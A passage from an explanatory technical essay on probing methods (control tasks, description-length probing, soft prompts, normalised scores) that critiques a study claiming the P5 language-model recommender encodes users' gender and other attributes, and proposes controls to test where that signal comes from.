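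Hewitt and Liang turned this idea into a test called a control task. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

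| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a layer of 1,000 units gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so the extra capacity was used almost entirely for memorising. Ten units were enough for the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help, and it reduced the selectivity of the network with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

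Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising is a legitimate part of knowing a language. They also point out that the best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for anything new. Its accuracy is

1 − *u* × (1 − *m*)

where *u* is the share of test items that did not occur in training and *m* is the share of the most common label. The coin-flip example has *u* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.5, which gives 99%.

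Hua and colleagues divided their data by user, so *u* = 1 and a lookup table scores 50%. Any network, however large, would also score about 50% on the coin flips, so the selectivity of the seven-layer classifier would be about 25 points of AUC. High selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats as a sign that a representation encodes the property, would not be evidence of that here, because the classifier could have learned from the labels which films women prefer. The coin-flip test would still be worth running, because it would reveal any leak between the two groups of users, and repeated runs would show how far an uninformative score can stray from 50%.

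#### Random labels for films

A more demanding control would attach the random labels to films, which training and test users have in common. The researcher could randomly colour each film red or blue and label each user with the more common colour among their films. If films 136, 2778 and 1894 are red and films 798 and 1 are blue, user 10 is labelled red. To predict the colours of new users, a classifier would have to identify films from P5's vectors and learn each film's colour. If it predicted colour nearly as well as gender, we could infer little about P5 from its success with gender. A much lower score for colour would show that the vectors make gender easier to learn than an arbitrary property of the same films.

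*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also matches its controls to a probe's likely shortcut. The probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained new probes on labels shuffled only among states from the same position. The original probes' AUC was higher by an average of 28 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 26 points on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

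On MovieLens, a classifier could predict gender partly from the number of films a user has rated. *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) reports about 750,000 ratings from 4,331 men and 250,000 from 1,709 women, or roughly 173 per man and 146 per woman. Shuffling the gender labels among users with similar numbers of ratings would show how much of the classifier's score this difference explains.

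### How much effort the probe needs

Two probes can have the same accuracy even if one finds an obvious pattern and the other needs a huge network and thousands of examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating probing as sending a message. Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when *p* is 0.1.

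Bob cannot decode the message without the same probe, so the cost of the probe has to count as well. In one version of the method, Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe, and both of them train identical probes on it. Alice uses those probabilities to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With *K* classes and *t*₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

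L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ P_θᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | their vectors)

Here θᵢ are the parameters of the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, which makes the message longer even if its final accuracy is high.

Voita and Titov applied this to parts of speech, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer above the word vectors, the probe was 97.5% accurate on real labels and 91.9% on random ones. The accuracies differed by less than 6 points, but the random labels took far more effort, needing 515 kilobits to send against 96 for the real ones. On the word vectors themselves, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random labels still needed a longer message, at 302 kilobits against 173.

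Given only that 28% of the 5,436 MovieLens users in the training group are women, encoding each user's gender takes about 0.86 bits, or 4,670 bits in total. If the evidence for women and for men again follows bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 74.71% corresponds to a reduction of about 0.12 bits per user. A probe that used this evidence perfectly from the first user would reduce the total by about 650 bits, or 14%.

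The seven-layer classifier would save less because it would have to learn the pattern from the labels as they are sent. With perhaps millions of parameters and a few hundred labelled users, it could make enough confident wrong predictions in the early blocks to cancel out the saving. A linear probe might produce a shorter message even if its final AUC were lower. Nobody appears to have calculated these lengths for P5, but doing so requires no new data. It could also show whether gender is easier to learn from P5's vectors or from a plain list of films.

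### Whether a soft prompt learns or recalls

Soft prompts raise the same problem, since training could put facts into the prompt that are missing from the language model. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied this with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They had it complete sentences such as "Dante was born in". BERT got 31.1% of the facts right with handwritten prompts and 48.6% with soft prompts trained on other facts of the same type.

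BERT may store fewer than 48.6% of the facts, because a trained probe can guess some answers from patterns in its training data. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the words in each name, without a language model, and it got 24.6% right. It had learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

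They then trained soft prompts on a copy of BERT with random parameters, which cannot know any facts. The prompts still produced some correct answers. Most were the most common answer for that type of fact, but some could not be explained that way. The researchers also divided the test facts into two groups. A fact went into the easy group if the simple classifier could predict it, or if a BERT model with randomly reset parameters or word vectors could predict it after training on the same facts.

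| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Soft prompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

The soft prompt gained 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones. It probably achieved much of the gain on easy facts by learning from the training data. The gain on hard facts is better evidence that the prompt helped BERT recall facts, although a more capable classifier might have predicted some of those too.

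In the P5 experiment, the film numbers could play the same role as the words in a name. The soft prompt was trained on thousands of users who had watched many of the same films as the test users, so it could have learned which film numbers tend to go with "Male" even if P5 had not grouped users or films in any way related to gender.

#### Soft prompts and classifiers on an untrained model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared soft prompts with classifiers in *Probing via Prompting*. They used trained prefixes, the type of soft prompt that Hua and colleagues probably used, to get grammatical information from GPT-2. They then repeated the tests on a GPT-2 with random parameters, where a method that contributes nothing of its own to the score should do no better than always guessing the most common class. The table shows each method's accuracy on two of their five tasks.

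| Method | Parts of speech, trained GPT-2 | Parts of speech, random GPT-2 | Named entities, trained GPT-2 | Named entities, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 94.3 | 13.1 | 93.8 | 15.9 |
| Two-layer classifier | 94.0 | 47.9 | 88.4 | 35.9 |
| Linear classifier | 89.6 | 38.8 | 87.8 | 29.8 |
| Most common class | 12.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

On the random model, the two-layer classifier labelled almost half the words correctly. Random parameters scramble the input but still give different words different vectors, which the classifier can learn to match to labels. The soft prompt learned to do little more than predict the most common class.

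Hewitt and Liang's control task gave the opposite result. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan assigned each word a random part of speech, the soft prompt was 74.5% accurate on the trained GPT-2, versus 69.6% for the two-layer classifier and 48.8% for the linear one. By this measure, the soft prompt was the least selective of the three. But on the random GPT-2, its accuracy on the same labels dropped to 7.7%. The score on a control task therefore depends on the language model as well as the probe, so it doesn't isolate what the probe can learn by itself.

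The random model probably makes soft prompts look better than they are. A soft prompt works through all the model's layers, so it is very difficult to train when those layers produce noise. The same prompt could learn much more from its labels in a working model. Both research teams recognised that random parameters make prompts harder to train.

For P5, the original T5 would be a better control than a model with random parameters. T5 can process numbers such as 1991 and 29, but it has not learned which films the same people watch. A researcher could train the classifier and the soft prompt on T5 with the same prompts and users. If the classifier still reached an AUC of about 75%, P5's training on viewing histories would have contributed little or nothing to the classifier's score. If it reached only 60%, that training would account for much of the original result. The GPT-2 results suggest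 that the soft prompt's 70.84% may be better evidence about P5 than the classifier's higher score, but we can't tell without this control.

### Information that the prompt already contains

The limit that Pimentel and colleagues apply to probes, that computing vectors cannot add information about an attribute *A*, is called the data-processing inequality. For a prompt *X* and the encoder's computation *h*,

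I(A; h(X)) ≤ I(A; X)

Anyone who has *X* can compute *h*(*X*), so *h*(*X*) can't reveal more about *A* than *X* does. The same reasoning applies to later steps, such as averaging the vectors of a user's tokens.

The inequality would make probes pointless if everyone could use all the information in the prompt, but people and classifiers have limited data and computing power. *Conditional probing* gives the example of an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the decrypted version but is not useful to a reader without the key.

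*Usable information* captures this difference by limiting which probes count. For a set of probes *V*, such as all linear ones, the remaining uncertainty about *A* given the vectors *R* is the lowest average loss that any probe in the set can achieve:

H_V(A | R) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*(A | R)

Usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without the vectors:

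I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R)

If *V* includes every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, computation can increase it. In the earlier example, the numbers *a* and *b* had the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. A linear probe gets 0 bits about gender from *a* and *b*. If a model multiplies them, the product is positive for women and negative for men, so a linear probe gets the full 1 bit from it. P5 might do something similar by turning a list of films into a few numbers that describe a user's taste.

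#### Adding the vectors to what the input already gives

Conditional probing tests whether a model has done this kind of useful work. A researcher trains one probe on a baseline, such as the list of films, and another on the baseline and the model's vectors together. The improvement from adding the vectors is the model's contribution. Testing the vectors alone could miss this contribution, because vectors that had lost some details of the input could score below the baseline even if they added something new.

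A simple comparison suggested that ELMo's first layer provided 0.20 bits about parts of speech beyond the word vectors, and its second layer 0.16. When the researchers included the word vectors in both probes, the figures rose to 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the second layer's apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied.

On MovieLens, P5's vectors would probably help most when few users have labels. P5 learned which films tend to go together from everyone's viewing history, while a classifier that reads film lists learns only from the labelled users. With 5,436 labelled users, the classifier can learn many of the same patterns itself, but with 100, P5's vectors might help it a good deal. A service would have few labelled users if few members had filled in their profiles.

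### Floors, ceilings and normalised scores

*How High Is 0.6?*, by Pranjal Garg, proposes a scale for judging a probe's score. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the target, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input. The normalised score is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means that the probe did as well as the simple features, 1 means that it recovered everything they missed, and a negative value means that it did worse.

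Garg gives the example of probes that predict where places are from a language model's vectors for their names. For places around the world, a probe on the largest Llama 2 model explained 91% of the variation in location, and the spelling of the names alone explained 61%. With the ceiling set at 100%, U is (91 − 61)/(100 − 61), or 0.77, so the model added a lot. For places in New York City, the probe explained 36% and spelling 33%, which gives a U of only 0.04. Names there often include a borough or a number, which already suggests the location.

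The letters of a name contain all the information the model receives, but the floor measures only what a simple classifier can learn from them with the same training examples as the probe. A better classifier could raise the floor, so a high U is reliable only if reasonable alternatives have been tried.

#### Reading a chatbot user's gender

The probes that Chen and colleagues trained on LLaMa2Chat-13B were between 94% and 98% accurate on their role-played conversations. To get each probe's input, they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and took the model's vector for the final token. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short letter sequences.

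| Attribute | Most common group | Word and letter counts | Probe on the model's vectors | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 | 0.27 |
| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 | 0.14 |

For gender, the rounded figures give a U of (94 − 92) / (100 − 92), or 0.25. Garg's value of 0.27 comes from more precise figures. Neither value should be taken literally, because the probe's two-point lead over the floor could easily be chance. The floor has a 95% interval from 89% to 94%, which corresponds to a U from about 0.45 down to 0. The probe's score has a standard error of about 1 point from 480 test conversations, and Chen and colleagues report the layer that did best on those same conversations.

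The clues were mostly in what the user wrote. Word counts from the user's messages alone predicted gender correctly 91% of the time. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama 2, its accuracy for gender fell to 76%, which suggests it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style of portraying men and women.

Testing the probe across the two sources in the same way would be more informative. If its accuracy stayed near 94%, wording alone could not explain that accuracy. Garg found a similar result for probes that detect whether a statement is true. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations, classifiers using word and letter counts were 49% accurate, while the published probes were 97% accurate.

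#### Deeper layers and real users

The rise in accuracy in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues cite as evidence of a user model, could also occur if the model did something simpler, such as only collecting revealing words from the user's messages. Their probe reads the last word of the added sentence, which is the same for every user. Before the first layer, the vector for that word contains nothing about the conversation, and information can reach it only as attention mixes in other tokens. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth in either case. The rise shows that information about the user reaches that position, but not in what form.

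They also tested the probes on 19 real people. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. Across all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Random guessing among the available groups would average about 36%, so the probes had clearly picked up some regularity.

But the participants were unusually similar. All had at least a college degree, 17 of the 19 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. The probes used "adult" for everyone from 18 to 64 and had one category for college and above. If the two oldest participants were under 65, always answering "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right 86% of the time. The 78% could therefore come largely from a tendency to choose "adult" and "college". A word-count classifier tested on these conversations would be a useful comparison, particularly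 for gender, where the group was more evenly divided.

LLaMa2Chat may still have a user model, as Garg acknowledges. It could infer a user's gender from the same words that a word-count classifier uses, in which case a probe would score about the same as the classifier. Testing for a user model requires conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute, or experiments that change the model's vectors.

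### The missing floor for MovieLens

Hua and colleagues did not test a classifier that reads the films directly, but other researchers have trained such classifiers on MovieLens. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a user's gender can be inferred from ratings alone with high accuracy, given relatively few users who disclose theirs. Strucks and colleagues later repeated the work on MovieLens-1M. Both studies used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90% of the users each time, the same share that Hua and colleagues used.

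| Source | What the method reads | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Weinsberg and colleagues | Which films the user rated | 81 |
| Weinsberg and colleagues | The ratings, with logistic regression | 85 |
| Strucks and colleagues | Which films the user rated | 77 |
| Strucks and colleagues | The ratings, with logistic regression | 81 |
| Hua and colleagues | P5's vectors, with a seven-layer classifier | 74.71 |
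| Hua and colleagues | P5 with a soft prompt | 70.84 |

Two other studies report similar results for logistic regression on ratings, with an AUC of 82% in *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (2014) and 86% in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025). P5's prompts contain film numbers but no ratings, so the fairest comparison is with the methods that use only which films a user rated. The lower of the two figures for those methods, 77%, is above both of P5's scores. With 77% as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, U for the seven-layer classifier is (74.71 − 77) / (100 − 77), or −0.10.

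An attacker with someone's full viewing history would therefore do better to use it directly than to run it through P5. The classifier's score is not evidence that P5 inferred more about gender than a simple method can learn from the same kind of data.

#### The length of the history

This comparison may be unfair to P5 because the direct methods used complete histories, averaging 166 films, while the published P5 prompts list five. If P5 always received such short histories, the floor should be lower.

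If each film provided the same amount of independent evidence about gender and a full history gave an AUC of 81%, five films would give only about 56%. The real figure is probably higher, because films overlap in what they reveal and so each additional one adds less. Strucks and colleagues found that their classifier stopped improving once a user had about 200 ratings. Still, five films are unlikely to be enough for an AUC of 75%. If the prompts were that short, much of the signal must have come from what P5 had learned about the user number.

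To settle this, a researcher would give a simple classifier exactly the films in each prompt, with the same users for training and testing. This should be possible with the original data and little computing power. The researcher should try several methods, because small choices affect accuracy. When Strucks and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the accuracy of their logistic regression rose from 76% to 81%.

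The Insurance results need the same check. The simple classifier would receive 21 yes-or-no values for each customer, one per product. If those values predicted marital status with an AUC of about 76%, P5 would have added nothing to its best result on that dataset.

#### Changing the films in the prompt

Weinsberg and colleagues also developed BlurMe, a way to hide gender that could serve as another test of where P5's signal comes from. It adds ratings for films typical of the opposite gender. In its most effective version, adding 10% more ratings reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression from 80.2% to 2.5%. Strucks and colleagues point out that this doesn't hide gender, because an attacker who knows about the change can reverse every prediction and be right 97.5% of the time. The effect also depends on the classifier. On rescaled ratings, Strucks and colleagues' version of the method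 reduced accuracy only from 81% to 70%.

For P5, a researcher could add films typical of women to the prompts of male users, keep the user numbers unchanged and apply the already trained classifier. If it then classified these men as women, it must have been relying on the films in the prompt. If most of its predictions stayed the same, the user number would be the more likely source.

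## What the model's parameters hold about a user

Hua and colleagues conclude that P5's parameters contain information about users' attributes. A score above chance supports this conclusion only if the information did not come from the prompt. The information a classifier uses to recover an attribute could come from three sources, and more than one can contribute to the same score.

| Source of the attribute | What the parameters contribute | Is the user number enough? | Does it work for someone absent from training? |
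|---|---|---|---|
| A stored fact | A link between this user number and this person's habits or attributes | Yes | No |
| An inferential skill | General regularities, such as which films go together | No | Yes |
| A cue in the prompt | Little or nothing | No | Yes |

If P5 has stored facts about user 23, an attacker with a copy of the model and her user number doesn't need her viewing history to recover them. Deleting that history from the service's records would not remove the facts from the model. If P5 has only learned a general skill of inferring attributes from viewing histories, the attacker needs her history as well.

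### How predicting films can sort users by gender

A recommender can store information related to gender without any gender labels. Suppose that each user has a single number *u*, each film has a single number *v*, and the model predicts

P(watched) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u* × *v*))

Suppose also that films 10 and 20 already have the value 1, because much the same people watch them, and that films 30 and 40 have the value −1. Every user starts at *u* = 0, which gives each film a probability of 50%. Training then changes *u* in proportion to

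Σ (*y* − P) × *v*

where *y* is 1 for a film the user watched and 0 for any other film. For user 1, who watched films 10 and 20, each of the four terms is 0.5, so the sum is 2. With a step size of 0.5, *u* becomes 1.

| User | Films watched | Sum | New *u* | Gender (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20 | 2 | 1.0 | woman |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | woman |
| 3 | 30, 40 | −2 | −1.0 | man |
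| 4 | 10, 30, 40 | −1 | −0.5 | man |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | unknown |

A classifier trained on the first four users would learn that a positive *u* means "woman" and predict "woman" for user 5. Users 2 and 5 watched different films, but those films have the same value, so the two users have the same *u*. The prediction could still be wrong, since a man who watched only film 20 would also have a *u* of 0.5.

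In this small model, *u* is a parameter, so the model stores the information about user 5. P5 has no such parameter for each user. It would have to link the tokens "user", "_" and "23" to a taste through parameters that all users share. If the prompt lists the films, P5 could instead compute something like *u* from the list, without having stored anything about the person.

### Prompts with and without a history

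The closest test in the P5 experiment compares prompts for direct recommendation, which identify the user only by number, with prompts for sequential recommendation, which add a history. These are the AUC scores on Insurance:

| Attribute | User number only | With purchase history |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.11 | 50.13 |
| Age | 50.09 | 56.92 |
| Occupation | 53.28 | 57.87 |
| Marital status | 69.25 | 76.37 |

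The score for marital status is 19 points above chance when the prompt leaves out the customer's purchase history, and 26 points above when it includes the history. The score for age is above chance only with the history. At face value, P5 stored some information about customers' marital status during training, but inferred the little it revealed about age from the purchases in the prompt.

The gains of 5 to 7 points could be due to chance if the test group had only about 123 customers, but they would be convincing if it had about 4,000. The 69.25% for marital status is well above chance with either group size.

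A more serious problem is that the prompts without a history contain a list of candidate items as well as a user number. Hua and colleagues describe the list as one correct item and 100 random "negative samples", a term that normally means items the user has not chosen. On MovieLens this reveals little, because the user's real choice is only one of 101 films. But the insurance data cover only 21 products. If the list reached 100 negative samples by repeating products the customer did not hold, the products missing from it would mostly be ones the customer held. A classifier could then recover much of the history from a prompt meant to contain none.

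Hua and colleagues do not explain how they built these lists. The age score is some evidence against a complete leak, since a list that revealed a user's whole history should have raised the score above 50.09%. *OpenP5* (Xu, Hua and Zhang, 2023), a platform for building recommenders of this kind, uses a cleaner prompt that asks what to recommend to a user identified by number in a named dataset and lists no candidates.

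For both age and occupation, Hua and colleagues report exactly the same AUC and recommendation accuracy before and after adding a prompt trained to hide the attribute. They probably saw no need to hide attributes that were already close to chance, and repeated the original figures. But if they copied the later figures back instead, the 50.09% and 53.28% would describe a model with the attribute already hidden, and the apparent effect of history on those two attributes would mean nothing.

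#### The identical MovieLens scores

On MovieLens, the AUCs for all three attributes are the same to two decimal places in the tables with and without histories. Such agreement is very unlikely, because including a history changed the model's recommendations. P5 ranked the correct film first 20.57% of the time without a history and 30.34% with one.

The table for prompts without a history gives an occupation score of 56.50%, but this is the soft prompt's score, obtained with the user's films in the input. After P5 was trained to hide the attributes, its MovieLens scores were also identical with and without histories.

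Hua and colleagues almost certainly measured the MovieLens scores once and printed them twice. So nobody knows how well a classifier can predict gender from P5 when the prompt contains only a user number, which is the result most relevant to their claim about the parameters.

### Recommenders that store users and recommenders that read histories

Conventional recommenders separate storage from inference more clearly. Matrix factorisation keeps a vector for each user among its parameters. SASRec, a model that processes a list of items from left to right, computes its vectors from the history. BERT4Rec also starts from the history but processes it in both directions. Hua and colleagues report these AUC scores for MovieLens:

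| Attribute | Matrix factorisation | SASRec | BERT4Rec | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80.22 | 91.90 | 78.52 | 74.71 |
| Age | 82.37 | 92.06 | 73.35 | 67.40 |
| Occupation | 61.32 | 76.57 | 64.79 | 56.50 |

The matrix factorisation scores show that parameters can hold considerable information about a user's gender and age even though training used no labels. Li and colleagues had earlier found similar figures. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from three other recommenders that learn a vector for each user. It trained classifiers on 80% of MovieLens users and tested them on the rest. The shares of men and women identified correctly averaged between 70% and 75%. If the classifier scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 77% to 83%.

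Feng and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the classifier. It reached 74.9% with one layer, 75.4% with two and 73.8% with four, so a simple weighted sum was enough to read gender from these vectors, as the small example with *u* would predict. The same information could be much harder to read in P5 because it isn't stored in a separate place.

SASRec's scores are surprisingly high. Its only input about a user is the list of films, yet it scores 91.90% for gender, well above the 77% to 86% that simple classifiers achieve directly from films and ratings. The order of the films may add information, or the classifier trained on SASRec's vectors may have been better. Parts of the same user's history may also have been in both the training and the test data, which would let a classifier recognise individual users. The Insurance results add to the doubt, because SASRec scores 88.04%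 for occupation there and no other model exceeds 59%.

BERT4Rec also takes a user's history as input, but its scores for gender and age are lower than those of matrix factorisation. We therefore can't safely conclude from SASRec alone that models that take a history as input reveal more than models that store a vector for each user.

On Insurance, matrix factorisation scores 57.94% for age and 58.25% for occupation. P5 scores well below both figures when given only the user number, but within about a point of them when given the purchase history. A plausible explanation is that matrix factorisation compresses each customer's purchases into a stored vector, while P5 stores less and needs the purchases in its input. For marital status, though, P5 scores 69.25% without the history, close to the 71.30% for matrix factorisation.

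### Facts that general language models have memorised

A language model can also store the attribute itself, if the labels were in its training text. The public MovieLens-1M dataset includes a file listing every user's number, gender, age, occupation and zip code. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) told nine models to act as the dataset, showed them example records and then gave them a user number. The models reproduced between 5.84% and 17.38% of the user records. These matches suggest memorization, because a model could guess a gender but would rarely guess a whole record with the right zip code.

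These results conflict with later ones. Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, used a program to search for better prompts for the two smallest models and applied the same exact-match test.

| Model and record | Handwritten prompt | Best automatic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, films | 1.93% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, users | 10.98% | below 0.1% |
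| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 2.68% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, users | 13.26% | below 0.1% |

The search recovered ten times as many films but almost no users, which is unexpected. Colacicco and colleagues blame the way tokenizers split up numbers, but this doesn't explain why the handwritten prompts worked. They also tested whether the 1B model's internal vectors distinguish real user records from invented ones, using a method that needs no labels. The method was right 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Until someone explains the discrepancy between the search and the handwritten prompts, the figures for memorised users are doubtful, at least for small models.

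*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) found that language models had memorized little of users' viewing histories. Given all but the last of a MovieLens user's interactions and asked for the missing one, Llama 8B was right about 0.03% of the time, Mistral 0.18% and GPT-OSS 120B 0.22%. A random choice among 3,900 films would be right 0.026% of the time, so Llama did no better than guessing. By contrast, Di Palma and colleagues report that their models reproduced 2% to 9% of interactions.

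A recommender built on a recent language model may therefore have had its users' genders in its training data. A memorised record would help recover a gender only if the recommender kept the original MovieLens user numbers. Further training on recommendations also leaves traces. *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems* describes an attack that detects whether a record was in the training data of recommenders built from T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA3. Such traces show that a model has stored something about a record, but not that anyone could recover a gender from it.

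### Attributes written in the prompt

When a prompt states the user's gender, a recovery method may only be extracting it from the prompt. The prompt-reconstruction attack in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* targeted recommenders whose prompts included a sentence such as "The user is a 25-year-old female". For films, it recovered both age and gender correctly in 87% of cases.

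The researchers then weakened the recommender by mixing random prompts into its training data. Its AUC for predicting whether a user would like a film fell from 65.8% to 58.9%, but the attack still recovered age and gender in 82.7% of cases. If the attack had relied on what the model had learned about viewers, this change should have reduced the attack's success more. On a different recommender, which combines text with vectors from a conventional system, the attack recovered both attributes in only 50% of cases, so processing can lose even a plainly stated fact.

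P5's prompts never state a gender. Their cues are the films themselves, which a classifier could use with little help from P5.

### What user and film numbers can carry

A number seems to contain no information about taste, but this depends on who assigned it and how. Xu and colleagues offer three ways of numbering items:

- Random numbering gives each item an arbitrary number. Items 2048 and 2049 may have nothing in common, although both start with the token "20".
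- Sequential numbering goes through the users in turn and gives the next free number to each item that does not have one yet. Items that one user chose in succession often receive neighbouring numbers.
- Collaborative numbering groups items that the same people tend to choose and gives the members of a group shared tokens.

Suppose sequential numbering has reached 2041, and the next user watched eight romances that no earlier user had watched. Those romances become films 2041 to 2048. The token "20" is now associated with romances, so a classifier could use it to predict gender even from an untrained recommender.

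Hua, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Index Item IDs for Recommendation Foundation Models*, deliberately design item numbers so that similar items share as many tokens as possible. They found that random numbers can make recommendations much worse. On Amazon beauty products, the correct item was among the top five 2.1% of the time with random numbers, compared with 3.9% when every item had its own new token. So any attribute score obtained with sequential or collaborative numbers could partly reflect the numbering.

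User numbers can carry information too, because users 2301 and 2302 may share the token "23". The shared token would help a classifier if users with nearby numbers were alike, for example because a group of students joined MovieLens on the same day or because the insurer sorted its file by branch. The 69.25% for marital status could then come from the order of the customers. A researcher could check this by predicting each customer's marital status from the customers with the nearest numbers, without using P5. If that also scored close to 69%, the 69.25% would not be evidence of anything P5 had learned.

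### The missing controls

Four controls would help to identify the source of P5's scores.

| Control | If P5 stored facts | If P5 has an inferential skill | If the prompt or the numbering supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Chance | Much lower score | Still above chance |
| Model before recommendation training | Chance, unless it had memorised the dataset | Lower score | Still above chance |
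| Shuffled user numbers | Predictions follow the number | Predictions follow the history | Depends on whether the cue is in the number or the films |
| Users absent from recommender training | Chance | Above chance | Above chance |

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run any of these controls on attribute recovery from a recommender built on a language model. For conventional recommenders, Feng and colleagues say that user vectors do not adequately reflect the attributes early in training. This suggests that an untrained model would score low, but they report no measurement. In one experiment they removed the recommendation task, and the classifier's score fell to 50%. This result does not show how an untrained model would score, because their defence against attribute recovery was still operating.

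A researcher could test whether a trained P5 relies on the user number or on the films by giving user 10's history to user 23 and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes. Ruling out an effect of the original order would require training a new P5 with randomly assigned user numbers. The films could keep their numbers, which should limit any loss of accuracy.

Leaving some users out of P5's training is the most direct test of whether their attributes can be recovered without stored facts about them. Hua and colleagues held back only each user's latest choices when they trained P5, so its training data included the people they later used to test the classifier. A researcher could train P5 on 80% of MovieLens users, train the classifier on the same people, and then give both models the histories of the remaining 20% under unused user numbers. If the classifier still reached about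 75% for gender, P5 would not need stored facts about a person to produce that score. A large fall would suggest that it did need them, provided that P5 could still recommend films to the new users reasonably well.

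## Whether the model uses the attribute it encodes

A classifier can predict gender from P5's vectors even if gender plays no part in which films P5 recommends.

### Encoding information that cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. A probe trained on one such model's vectors still classified new sentences as past or present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model's training sentences had mixed tenses, the probe accuracy was 82.9%.

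Much of this information came from word vectors that the researchers took from an earlier model. When they started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two versions of the task.

In a second experiment, models learned to tell whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a random position in half the strings. The "c" didn't affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it from the models' vectors far more often than chance. The probe did less well when the vectors were small.

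Unlike these examples, gender is related to film choice, so P5 could benefit from using either gender itself or only a related taste, such as the liking for musicals in the earlier example.

### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing a property from a model's vectors and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They start by training a linear probe to predict the property. The probe's weights define a direction *w*, which they scale to length 1. They then subtract the part of each vector *h* that lies along it:

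h′ = h − (h · w) w

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The probe relied only on the first number, which is now 0 for everyone. A new probe may find the property along another direction, so the process repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.

They applied this to BERT's final vectors and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time, because in this test the word was visible in the input.

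| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common class | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

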